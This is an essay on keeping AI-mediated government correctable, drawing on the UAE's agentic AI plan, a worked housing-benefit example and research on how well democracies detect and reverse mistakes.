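# Keeping AI-mediated government correctable by the people it governs

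## What does it mean for a government that uses AI to be correctable?

Governments now use artificial intelligence to advise ministers and judges, settle claims for public money and run routine services. AI-mediated government is government in which AI systems advise on, make or carry out public decisions. Like any government, it makes mistakes, and it is correctable to the extent that the people it governs can get those mistakes noticed, stopped and repaired. In one traditional defence of democracy, its chief merit is that it finds and reverses mistakes, because the people who suffer from them can complain, dissent and, if nothing else works, remove those responsible. How far that defence applies to a government that relies on AI depends first on what the AI does.

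### Adviser, decision-maker and agent

An advisory system informs a person who formally decides. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe how Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, began using AI in 2024 for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. The judge still makes the ruling. The United Arab Emirates launched an AI adviser for its Cabinet in September 2026, as Al Amir reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026).

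The output of a decision system takes effect unless someone intervenes. Schneier and Sanders give the example of Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme that mainly serves older people. Private insurers run a part of it known as Medicare Advantage, and they widely use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage, affecting about thirty million people. Late in 2025 the agency in charge of Medicare added a programme that rewards vendors for using AI to turn down "wasteful" treatment requests quickly. An algorithm used in this way is a decision system if its refusals take effect without anyone reviewing them. If a refusal needs a doctor's signature first, the algorithm is an adviser, at least formally.

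An AI agent can manage a process and coordinate several actions on its own, whereas a chatbot answers questions, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026). The UAE launched its first four federal agents in May 2026, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The technical support agent manages IT services, while the procurement and customer service agents help staff to work faster, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026). So a system called an agent may in practice work as an adviser.

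These roles matter for correction because they affect how much has already happened by the time anyone can object. A judge can ignore bad advice before it affects a litigant, but a patient learns of a wrong refusal after it has taken effect. An agent's mistake may have set off further actions before anyone can object, a problem that Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call action amplification in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. A small misreading can lead an agent to modify data, change permissions or start a process that nobody can reverse.

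### The UAE's plan for half of its government

Schneier and Sanders did not expect anyone to be "fully governed by AI" soon, but a plan that the UAE announced four months later goes some way toward that. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, pledged to move half of the government's sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". He expected AI to evaluate results and make improvements in real time as well. He also said that the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they made the change (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, 2026).

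At the end of 2026, the plan has an approved strategy and its first few agents, but most of what it needs is still being built. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services to convert, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to the Dubai Media Office. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) reported in June that the minister in charge had restated the two-year goal. On 25 November the Cabinet approved the full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents. It also reviewed the plan for Mira, an assistant that will let people request government services in their own words from March 2027. Two days later the government named the first 17 technology partners for FedAI, Gokulan reported.

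Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time that government operations take by at least 50 per cent, and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. The Cabinet also listed the 50 per cent conversion as a goal, but gave no figure for the share already converted. Its wording has also become looser. In April the prime minister spoke of autonomous decision-making, but in November the Cabinet aimed at "models supported by Agentic AI", which could mean either a clerk using an AI assistant or a system that decides alone. The UAE is a federation of monarchies whose residents cannot vote the prime minister out, so the plan is a better guide to the scale that governments now contemplate than to how a democracy would proceed.

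### Case errors, rule errors and aim errors

Suppose that a country pays housing benefit through an AI system. A tenant receives whatever part of the monthly rent exceeds 30 per cent of monthly income:

benefit = rent − 0.3 × income

Ines, a hospital cleaner, pays 900 in rent and earns 2,000, so she should receive 900 − 600 = 300. One month she receives 150.

Perhaps the system has attached another woman's second job, which pays 500 a month, to Ines's file. It then calculates her income as 2,500, and 900 − 750 leaves 150. This is a case error, a wrong result for one person under a sound rule. An official can fix it by correcting one record.

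Or perhaps the system reads bank statements and counts every incoming payment as income. Ines moves 500 a month from her savings to pay bills, so her income again comes out at 2,500 and her benefit at 150. This time, every other tenant who draws on savings loses money too. A rule error is a fault in the rule, model or data that produces many wrong results. An official who corrects only Ines's benefit leaves the other tenants underpaid.

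The records and the software may also be faultless. Suppose the government wanted tenants to leave expensive districts, so it set the system to ignore the part of any rent above 750. Ines gets 750 − 600 = 150, as intended. A few years later the hospital cannot find cleaners who live within reach, and the public decides that it never wanted a city centre without people like Ines. In an aim error, the system does what its owners asked, but the public rejects the goal or comes to reject it. Inspecting the software will not reveal this kind of error. It is not always clear that there is an error, because every policy has opponents and their dislike of it does not settle the matter, so people have to argue it out politically.

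From the payment alone, Ines cannot tell which of these has happened to her.

### The correction chain

Before Ines gets her money back, someone must notice the mistake and someone must object to it. The objection must reach a body with authority, that body must change the practice, and the government must repair the harm already done. These steps form the correction chain.

The mistake about savings could go uncorrected at several stages. A payment of 150 looks like any other, and Ines may assume that the rules have changed. If she does suspect a fault, she needs time, a form she can understand and some confidence that complaining will not lose her the rest of the benefit. Her complaint may then go to call centre staff who can see her file but have no power over the software, and who close it as a single case although it is evidence of a fault affecting thousands of tenants. If it does reach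 the people who control the rule, they may quietly pay her and leave the rule unchanged. Even if the ministry corrects the rule from next month, it may keep what it withheld over the past two years, and some tenants will already have lost their homes.

Each link can act only on what the previous link passes on. A good tribunal can do nothing about an error that nobody has noticed, and an alert press achieves little if no one has the authority to change the software. A strong link therefore cannot make up for a missing one, and when every link is only fairly reliable, the losses compound. An auditor who finds the fault in the ministry's own data can take it to the minister without waiting for Ines, but someone still has to notice the fault and object to it, and in this case the auditor does both.

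An objection has to reach someone who can fix the error, and who that is depends on the error. A clerk can correct a file. Correcting the savings rule takes the team that runs the system, or a court with power over that team, and only the minister or parliament can lift the 750 limit. So a country may have a chain that works well for wrong files but hardly at all for wrong policies.

The governed here are all the people the decisions affect, and many of them cannot vote. Ines may be a foreign national, and her children depend on the benefit as much as she does. The UAE government intends Mira for every citizen, resident and visitor, according to Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026). Non-voters can influence elections only through voters who take up their case. This works worst for aim errors, because a majority may be content with a policy that burdens other people. Voters can replace one government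 after another without correcting a mistake that harms people who cannot vote. Non-voters therefore have to rely more on complaint procedures, courts and journalists.

### Accuracy, transparency and human oversight

A system can be accurate, open to inspection and under human supervision and still leave Ines without a remedy.

A system is correctable if people can undo its mistakes, however accurate it is. If the housing system gets 99.5 per cent of a million claims right, 5,000 households receive the wrong amount, and they will go on receiving it unless they have a way to challenge it. Accuracy also depends on the standard used to measure it, and the system with the 750 limit is perfectly accurate when judged against its instructions. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) similarly criticises the tests that developers run on AI agents for conflating the agent's accuracy with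 the reliability of the whole arrangement of people and machines around it.

If the ministry published every line of its software, tenants could read that transfers from savings count as income. This transparency would help them notice the fault, but no tribunal may hear a challenge to it. Tenants might also still not notice the fault. Kasneci and Kasneci cite studies in which people often accepted wrong recommendations from AI, and in which explanations did not reliably teach them when to trust it.

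Human oversight is the easiest safeguard for officials to have in name only. Someone who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. They recommend that organisations test whether reviewers can change outcomes, for instance by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

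Real oversight helps a great deal, but the overseer usually answers to the ministry. An official with ample time and full authority may enforce the 750 limit with great care. The UAE's assurances mostly concern this kind of control. Huda Al Hashimi, who spoke for the project at a workshop in August, summed it up as "Human leads, AI enables", in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In October the minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, described a "control tower" for following the agents' decisions, as reported in Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Experts interviewed for Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) wanted the country's governance frameworks to go beyond policy documents to operational controls. All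 of this concerns whether the government can control its agents, which is a separate matter from whether a resident can get a decision reversed.

### A question for safety reviews

Kasneci and Kasneci, both of the Technical University of Munich, build a general argument about AI safety on this distinction. They think safety work still focuses too much on visible failures, such as a shocking or plainly harmful answer. Once a system is part of ordinary work, they argue, the failures that matter most look plausible, arise from several components and people at once, build up over time, and weaken the checks that would have caught them. For example, two benefit offices might use systems that err equally often, but one has let go of the staff who know the rules because its system seemed so good. Fewer people there can recognise an error than in the office that kept its staff.

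Kasneci and Kasneci therefore want safety reviews to ask whether an AI system "improves or degrades the institution's error-correcting capacity" before anyone counts faster processing as progress. A reviewer would look at whether people can trace, contest and audit a decision, whether experts can override the system, and whether the institution learns from near misses. They also propose measuring the average time to detect a mistake and recover from it, the rate at which staff report near misses, and the share of seriously wrong outputs corrected before anyone acts on them.

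The paper is a perspective piece that organizes earlier research into a framework. It makes a good case for asking whether AI weakens correction, but it leaves the answer open and doesn't estimate how often this happens. The measures also have gaps. Average time to detection covers only detected mistakes, so an office that overlooks its worst errors can still score very well. The measures would miss the 750 limit entirely, because no output was wrong. According to the paper, safety-critical fields stay safe by keeping open the ways to report and learn from mistakes. That approach is harder to borrow when an office benefits from its mistakes. A pilot wants a safe landing as much as the passengers do, but a ministry that underpays its tenants saves money, so it has less reason to look for the error.

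In some institutions the answer may be favourable. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* argues that an imperfect AI auditor that never tires can interrupt a chain of errors when human attention fails. But few institutions can know. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, audits of whole systems and of the organisations that run them are uncommon in AI. The UAE Cabinet's November targets cover the share of operations converted, the time saved and the quality of outputs. A target in the spirit of Kasneci and Kasneci would limit how long a wrong decision may stand before someone finds and corrects it.

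## Are democracies good at finding and reversing their mistakes?

Philosophers who give an epistemic defence of democracy argue that it is valuable because it tends to reach better decisions, or because it tends to learn to make them over time. The second claim, unlike the first, doesn't require voters to be good judges. They can often choose badly, as long as the country then finds out and changes course.

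### Removing rulers without violence

The philosopher Karl Popper (1988) complained in *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. He wanted to ask instead how to set up a state so that "bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed". The simplest answer anyone has found is to let a majority dismiss the government. Popper did not think the majority would always, or even usually, be right. He thought that hardly any constitution could prevent mistakes, so people need a way to get rid of rulers who do too much harm. In an essay for Der Spiegel (1987), he sorted all states solely by whether their people had such a way. Britain and Denmark pass this test although they are monarchies, while the UAE would fail it.

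Voting out a government corrects a mistake only if voters know whom to blame. Popper wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment" on one governing party. He therefore disliked proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote and so tends to produce coalitions. Coalition partners can blame each other, and a leader whom most voters have rejected can stay in office with the help of a small party. Popper offered no data, but Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten's *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993) partly supports his point about blame. It compared elections in 19 industrial democracies and found that voters punished governments for a bad economy more consistently where responsibility was clear. That doesn't make a two-party system better overall, because voters with only two choices may have to accept one bad policy to escape another.

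Popper's answer also leaves much of the state untouched. He granted that civil servants are difficult, if not impossible, to hold to account, and civil servants run the benefit system. A new minister may never hear of the inherited rule that counts Ines's savings as income. A party that loses an election learns that voters were unhappy, but it has to guess which of its thousands of decisions was the mistake.

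### Are majorities good judges?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a more hopeful reason to count votes. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each person is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

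where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem is the result that if p is above one half, P rises with every pair of voters added and approaches certainty.

If three voters each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Even voters who are right only 51 per cent of the time reach about 98 per cent if there are 10,001 of them. But when voters are usually wrong, the majority is right less often than each voter is. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time with three voters and about 2 per cent with 101.

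Voters' independence matters as much as their competence. If all 101 voters copy their opinion from one newspaper that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time, and adding a million voters who copy the same newspaper would not make the majority more accurate.

In *The epistemology of democracy*, Elizabeth Anderson (2006) compared the jury theorem with two other models of how democracies gain knowledge, and thought it missed most of what makes democracy work. It treats voters as interchangeable, but real voters know different things because they live different lives. Discussion has no useful role in the model and mainly risks making people's errors alike. The model also ends with the vote count, so it leaves out later elections and protests.

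The political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson (2013), in *Defending The Priority of Democracy*, also question the assumption that political problems have correct answers. But they think critics exaggerate the problem of incompetent voters, and they cite a result by Christian List and Robert Goodin for elections with more than two options. If 40 per cent of voters tend to pick the best of three options and 30 per cent pick each of the others, a thousand independent voters will almost always give the best one the most votes, even though most of them choose a different one.

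*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), by Lu Hong and Scott Page, presents a theorem that people often shorten to "diversity trumps ability". In the paper's computer model, simulated problem solvers search a circle of 2,000 spots, each with a random value up to 100, for the highest value. Each solver always checks the same three distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a better spot, and stops when it finds none. In a group, the next member continues from where the last one stopped. Groups of the ten best individual solvers reached 92.6 on average, while groups of ten picked at random reached 94.5. The best solvers searched in similar ways, so they got stuck in the same places.

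The theorem holds only if the problem is hard, the solvers are all fairly good, and, for every solution short of the best, at least one of them can find an improvement. Everyone must also agree on what counts as better and recognise a better solution immediately. These conditions suit engineers who want a lighter bridge, but not voters who disagree about whether a city centre should have room for hospital cleaners, or who will learn what a policy does only years after adopting it.

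### Policy as an experiment

Anderson preferred the model of John Dewey, an American philosopher who wrote about democracy in the 1920s. Dewey wanted governments to treat a policy as a working hypothesis, watching its effects closely and standing ready to revise it. He thought ordinary people were indispensable for noticing those effects. In his comparison, the wearer of a shoe knows that it pinches, and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. Dewey left the investigation of facts to experts, but he answered the old claim that better judges should rule by arguing that experts who govern as a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve.

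In this model, an objection after the vote is useful information. Under the jury theorem it looks like a mistake, because if the majority is almost certainly right, those who go on disagreeing are almost certainly wrong. Fabienne Peter argued in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008) that accounts of democracy that put so much weight on correctness cannot explain why lasting disagreement might be productive. Continued criticism can bring out something nobody had properly understood.

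Anderson's main example, which draws on fieldwork by the economist Bina Agarwal, is community forestry groups in India and Nepal. These village groups manage local forests, and men ran most of the groups. To let damaged forests recover, many groups banned or restricted the collection of firewood, which was women's work. Women had to walk farther, burn poorer fuel or take wood secretly, and some groups kept strict bans after the forest could have supplied wood again. The women knew which plants had grown back and why people were breaking the rules, but they rarely attended the meetings or spoke at them. So the groups lost their best source of information about whether their rules were working.

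Agarwal's later paper, *Gender and forest conservation* (2009), tests whether including women helped by comparing 135 groups in Gujarat and Nepal. Forests improved more where women held a larger share of seats on the executive committee. In Nepal, all-female committees did better than others although they had received smaller and more degraded forests, so their results are hard to attribute to easier forests. But nobody assigned women to committees at random, and the groups that admitted them may have been better run in other ways.

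Experiments with whole countries are harder to interpret. Felix Gerlsbeck's *Experimental Democracy* (2013) discusses a dispute that followed the collapse of Iceland's banks in 2008. Britain and the Netherlands had compensated their citizens who lost savings in an Icelandic bank, and Iceland's parliament agreed to repay the two governments. The president vetoed the deal and sent it to a referendum, and voters rejected it. Economists and lawyers disagreed about what would follow, and the voters could hardly have known. In 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that Iceland had not broken its obligations. The voters' choice turned out well, but we can't tell from one good result whether they judged well or were lucky. Gerlsbeck therefore thinks it better to ask whether a political system gets feedback on its decisions and adapts, so that it makes progress over time even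 if it is often wrong.

### Watching the other institutions

Unelected officials such as foresters, tax inspectors and central bankers make most of a modern state's decisions, and it would be absurd to vote on each one.

 

Knight and Johnson accept that markets, courts and bureaucracies often handle particular problems better than voters could. They see democracy's special task as deciding which institution should handle which problem, and noticing when the arrangement stops working. Their reasoning, as Cosma Shalizi explains it in a review of their book *The Priority of Democracy*, is that people can hardly ever know in advance which institution will suit a problem, or when changed conditions will make it unsuitable, so they have to experiment and keep checking. Knight and Johnson claim that democracy is better than the alternatives at such experiments, at monitoring the results and at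 monitoring itself, according to a passage quoted in *Pragmatist theory of democracy* (2012).

The monitoring depends on people who lost the vote, because they have both a reason to look for the decision's faults and the standing to ask for another vote. Knight and Johnson's example is the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, when activists from ACT UP and other groups, many of them frightened and angry, confronted the US health agencies over the slow testing of antiviral drugs. They persuaded scientists and administrators to change how they tested and certified the drugs, and so changed what the agencies counted as good expert practice. The activists did not try to run the research themselves.

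In *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy* (Crooked Timber, 2013), the law professor Adrian Vermeule outlined two ways this kind of democracy might fail. Voters might start to meddle in every technical decision, or they might vote to abolish democracy. Knight and Johnson reply that voters will come to appreciate what specialised institutions do well, and that abolishing democracy would leave losers who press for its return. The second reply is weak, because a government that closes newspapers and bans parties takes away the standing losers need to do this effectively. Activists also need organisation and public attention, which the AIDS campaigners had and which a few thousand scattered benefit claimants usually lack.

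### When the majority is content

Losers can hope to win next time only if they might one day belong to a majority. Philip Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, argues that elections are not enough for people who never will. Elections make a government less likely to overlook a policy that everyone has reason to want, because rival parties competing for votes look for such policies. But elections are poor protection against a policy that serves only a majority or a well-connected few, because the people who benefit may be the ones who win. The people who lose out need to be able to challenge the decision before someone impartial, such as a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints about public bodies).

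Pettit compares the electorate to an author and people who challenge government decisions to editors. An editor has power over an article even without changing it, because the writer expects it to be read critically. Similarly, officials who expect a challenge may drop an unfair rule before anyone has to fight it. For this to work, people must share some idea of what counts as a good reason for a policy, the government must disclose what it is doing and why, and the public must trust the bodies that hear challenges.

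Majority votes alone may not even supply reasons to challenge. Suppose that three voters consider the limit on rents that drove cleaners like Ines out of the city centre:

| | The limit drives out hospital staff | If it does, the city should lift it | The city should lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Yes | No | No |
| Voter B | No | Yes | No |
| Voter C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

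Each voter is consistent, but majorities accept each premise and reject the conclusion. A critic who points out the contradiction has nobody to address, since no voter holds all three views. Pettit therefore prefers elected representatives to constant referendums. Representatives can notice that their decisions conflict, and critics can demand an explanation from them.

Elections can also create mistakes. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit describes a justice system that relies on community service and works well on the whole. If someone spared prison then commits a terrible crime, a politician can win votes by demanding harsher sentences, even if these cost more and prevent no crime. Governments may also favour districts where the vote is close. Pettit would hand such decisions to commissions that parliament controls only at a distance, as many countries do with electoral boundaries.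 In a later book, quoted in a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he speaks of "sometimes even sidestepping elected representatives". But a commission can make mistakes too, and voters will find it harder to influence than a minister.

Some philosophers reject defending democracy on the grounds that it corrects mistakes well. Matthew Festenstein's *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy* lists among the sceptics those who want to keep questions of truth out of politics and those who value democracy because it treats people as equals. If they are right, a poor record of correcting mistakes would not be a reason to give up democracy, though it would still matter to the people who suffer from those mistakes.

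### Famine, growth and the deaths of leaders

The best-known evidence that democracies correct mistakes concerns famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen observed that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that famines are fairly easy to stop because they seldom affect more than a tenth of the population, and a government can, at modest cost, restore that group's ability to buy food. Rulers often lack the information and motive to act, but in a democracy a free press informs them of the problem and the prospect of facing voters gives them a reason to fix it.

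Sen contrasted India with China. India's last great famine, in Bengal in 1943, took place under British rule, and after independence its governments kept several severe food shortages from growing into another. In China, the famine of 1958 to 1961 killed close to 30 million people while the government kept to the policies that had caused it. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and at the worst point the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

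Comparisons between two countries leave room for many other explanations. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess looked for the mechanism within India by comparing how much public food 16 states distributed when harvests failed between 1958 and 1992. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10 per cent fall in food production was associated with an increase of about 1 per cent in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile of circulation, the increase was more than 2 per cent. States with more newspaper readers may differ in other ways, but Sen's explanation predicts this pattern.

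Sen's rule has borderline cases. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had elected governments and deadly food crises, and scholars disagree about whether to call these famines. A more important limit comes from Sen's own work with Jean Drèze. *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) compared ordinary death rates in the 1980s, which were 12 per thousand in India and 7 per thousand in China. In India's population of 781 million, the difference came to about 3.9 million extra deaths a year, enough to exceed the toll of China's famine within eight years. India's democracy prevented famines but tolerated this everyday hunger and illness. Unlike a famine, chronic undernourishment has no date, doesn't make news, and doesn't force any minister to resign.

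Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson measured a much broader outcome, economic growth, across 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019). Countries often become democratic after an economic slump and might have recovered anyway, so the economists allowed for each country's earlier growth. In a separate test, they used waves of democratisation in the surrounding region, which a country's own slump does not cause. They found that democracy raised income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. Investment, schooling and economic reform also increased. This is good evidence that democracy does not hold back growth, but the gain could come from several things besides correcting mistakes.

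*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, comes closer to Popper's argument. It examines 57 cases since the Second World War in which a national leader died in office from illness or an accident. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. Growth shifted noticeably after autocrats died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but Jones and Olken found no clear effect in democracies. Democratic institutions seem to limit the damage one ruler can do, though they presumably also limit what an exceptionally good ruler can do.

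### What voters reward and punish

Elections can correct mistakes only if voters respond to the right things. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared US presidential election results with federal disaster spending, county by county, from 1988 to 2004. When relief payments in a county doubled, the president's party gained about half a percentage point of the vote there. Spending on preparation, such as flood defences, did not increase its vote share, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparation, as one would expect if politicians were responding to what wins votes.

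Sean Gailmard and John Patty showed with a formal model, in *Preventing Prevention* (2019), that even sensible voters may reward relief when they cannot tell whether preparation is worthwhile. People see the relief cheque, but they can't easily tell a prevented flood from good weather. Politicians may also misread the public. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), reports more support for preparation than legislators typically assume. However, support in a survey is weaker evidence than the votes Healy and Malhotra measured.

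Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels are far more pessimistic. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that voters punish governments for hardship, even hardship that no government could have prevented. In their most famous case, sharks killed four people off New Jersey in July 1916 and emptied the state's beach resorts. That November, President Woodrow Wilson did about three percentage points worse in the beach counties than his previous results there would have predicted. Achen and Bartels also studied a century of droughts and floods, and estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. They found that voters judged the economy mainly on the last few months before an election, which would mean that a government could survive three bad years if the economy improved shortly before the vote.

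The shark result has not held up well. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States and found no consistent effect on votes. The New Jersey result also shrank when they made reasonable changes to the analysis, such as which counties to include. Achen and Bartels answered that the politics of New Jersey in 1916 justified their choices. Fowler and Hall's larger sample deserves more weight, because a single election in one small state cannot settle whether shark attacks affect votes.

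Other critics accept that disasters move votes but deny that voters react blindly. Even a flood that nobody could prevent shows voters whether the levees were any good and how officials cope. *Make It Rain?* (2011), by John Gasper and Andrew Reeves, used county election results from 1970 to 2006 to separate the effect of the weather on votes from the effect of the government's response. Voters punished presidents and governors for storm damage itself, but they reacted much more strongly to what officials did about it. When a president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them.

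Voters' short memory for economic growth has a better-supported explanation, and perhaps a remedy. In *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014), Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz found that voters want to judge a president on the entire term but fall back on the final year because figures for it are easier to find and understand. When Healy and Lenz showed people in their experiments growth over the whole term in a simple form, the bias largely disappeared.

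### Which mistakes elections can reach

Brazil provides a rare test of whether voters act on misconduct that auditors uncover. In 2003 the federal government began to choose municipalities by lottery and audit how they had spent federal money. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compare similar mayors whose audits were published before or after the 2004 local elections. They report that where auditors had found two violations, publication before the vote cut a mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points. The effect was larger in places with a local radio station. Voters could not have inspected the accounts themselves, but they acted on the findings when auditors had produced them and broadcasters had passed them on.

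Publicity does not always work so well. Thad Dunning and colleagues coordinated seven trials, planned for six countries, of campaigns that told voters about politicians' performance. *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019) reports that, on average, the campaigns did not change how people voted. They mostly reached people individually, through leaflets or videos, whereas neighbours and rival candidates also talk about an audit that local radio discusses for weeks.

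Elections therefore work best against harm that is sudden, visible and widespread, and that voters can trace to someone on the ballot. Few faults in a benefit system are like that. Suppose the rule about savings underpays 20,000 tenants in a country with 30 million voters. Even if all of them could vote, knew the cause and changed sides because of it, they would move the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An error in a single case affects even fewer people, and no sensible voter would replace a government over it. Ines needs an official or a tribunal to correct her record, and the 20,000 tenants need an auditor, a journalist or a court to recognise that their separate complaints have the same cause.

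Aim errors are different because no tribunal can decide for a country what its city centres are for. If most people come to dislike the limit on rents, an election is the proper way to end it, and they also need only to know that the limit exists. If a contented majority keeps the limit, foreign cleaners who cannot vote have only the rights that a court will enforce against that majority.

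## If an AI judges better than people, why keep its decisions open to correction?

Suppose an AI came to judge public questions better than voters, ministers and judges do. People who overruled it would then be more likely to make a decision worse than better, so on this view a right to correct the AI would mostly add mistakes.

### Rule by the competent

Epistocracy is government by those who know most. Jason Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) defends a mild form of it, in which citizens would have to show some political competence before they could vote. He starts from jury trials. If jurors ignored the evidence, relied on a conspiracy theory, or convicted a man for being a Muslim, he argues, their verdict would have no authority over him, even if it happened to be right. His competence principle holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property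 by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or by people who are incompetent or morally unreasonable. Voters choose the governments that impose such decisions, so he considers universal suffrage unjust. He admits that a restricted vote would also be unjust, because some people could fairly object to it, but he thinks it would be less unjust and would probably produce better results.

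If incompetence disqualifies voters, an AI more competent than any of them might seem the natural ruler. In *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, Bartlett (2016) proposed something close to this. He took it as obvious that people have governed themselves badly. He argued that they can keep only about seven things in mind at once, although a national leader must deal with nearly 200 countries. They form hostile groups and enjoy the fight. Each generation must relearn what the last one knew, and when a driver dies in an avoidable crash, hardly any other driver learns from it, whereas a network of self-driving cars could pass the lesson to every car.

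John Danaher warns about government by algorithm in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), but he concedes a good deal to its defenders. Algorithms already predict better than human experts in some fields, and they can search tax records for evasion that an understaffed agency would miss. He also discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that a privileged majority may dislike algorithms partly because it cannot count on them to favour it. Danaher does not fully endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design might reduce those biases.

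Even on its own terms, this case does not support giving an AI the last word. Incompetence may be a reason to keep someone out of power, but it does not follow that competence is a reason to put someone in, just as a surgeon's brilliance does not remove the need for the patient's consent. Brennan drew this distinction himself in a comment on Econlib (2011). The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistaken inference the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost recalls in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026).

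Brennan also applies his principle to each decision separately. A defendant whose jury was incompetent still has a valid complaint, even if other juries did well. Likewise, someone whose case an AI decided from another person's file has a valid complaint, however good the AI's record is. Somebody has to be able to look at that case, so a right to competent decisions is hard to separate from a right to have them examined.

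Bartlett's cars learn quickly because a crash is obvious. An error is harder to notice when a benefit system counts savings as income. Until someone recognises it as a mistake, a network spreads it as efficiently as it would have spread a lesson. Bartlett himself expects government by AI to involve false starts and sometimes serious blunders.

### How long mistakes last

Suppose that a government needs 100 rules. An AI would get 2 of them wrong and officials would get 4 wrong, so the AI is the better judge. But people trust the AI and stop looking for its mistakes, and each one stands for ten years. Officials' rules attract complaints, and the government reverses each wrong one after a year. One way to compare them is to count the years that people spend under wrong rules:

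rule-years of error = number of wrong rules × years that each one stands

The AI makes 2 wrong rules that each last 10 years, which is 20 rule-years of error. The officials make 4 wrong rules that each last 1 year, which is 4 rule-years. People therefore live with five times as much error under the AI, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

The AI does as well as the officials if its mistakes last two years each, and better if they last less. If they still last ten years, it has to get fewer than 4 rules in 1,000 wrong to do better than the officials. The officials lose their advantage if they take more than five years to correct a rule, and the one year assumed here is generous for most bureaucracies. The best result comes from combining the AI's accuracy with the officials' speed of correction. If people could reverse the AI's mistakes within a year, there would be only 2 rule-years of error.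 The comparison is therefore a reason not to give up correction for accuracy, rather than a reason to prefer officials to AI.

The sum treats every mistake as equally harmful in every year. If each of the officials' mistakes did more than five times as much harm a year as each of the AI's, the AI would do less total harm even with its ten-year delays. Some harm also happens at once. When a government has to decide tonight whether to evacuate a town before a flood, reversing the decision next year helps nobody. Over 100 such decisions, the AI makes 2 mistakes and the officials make 4, so there is a strong case for following the AI.

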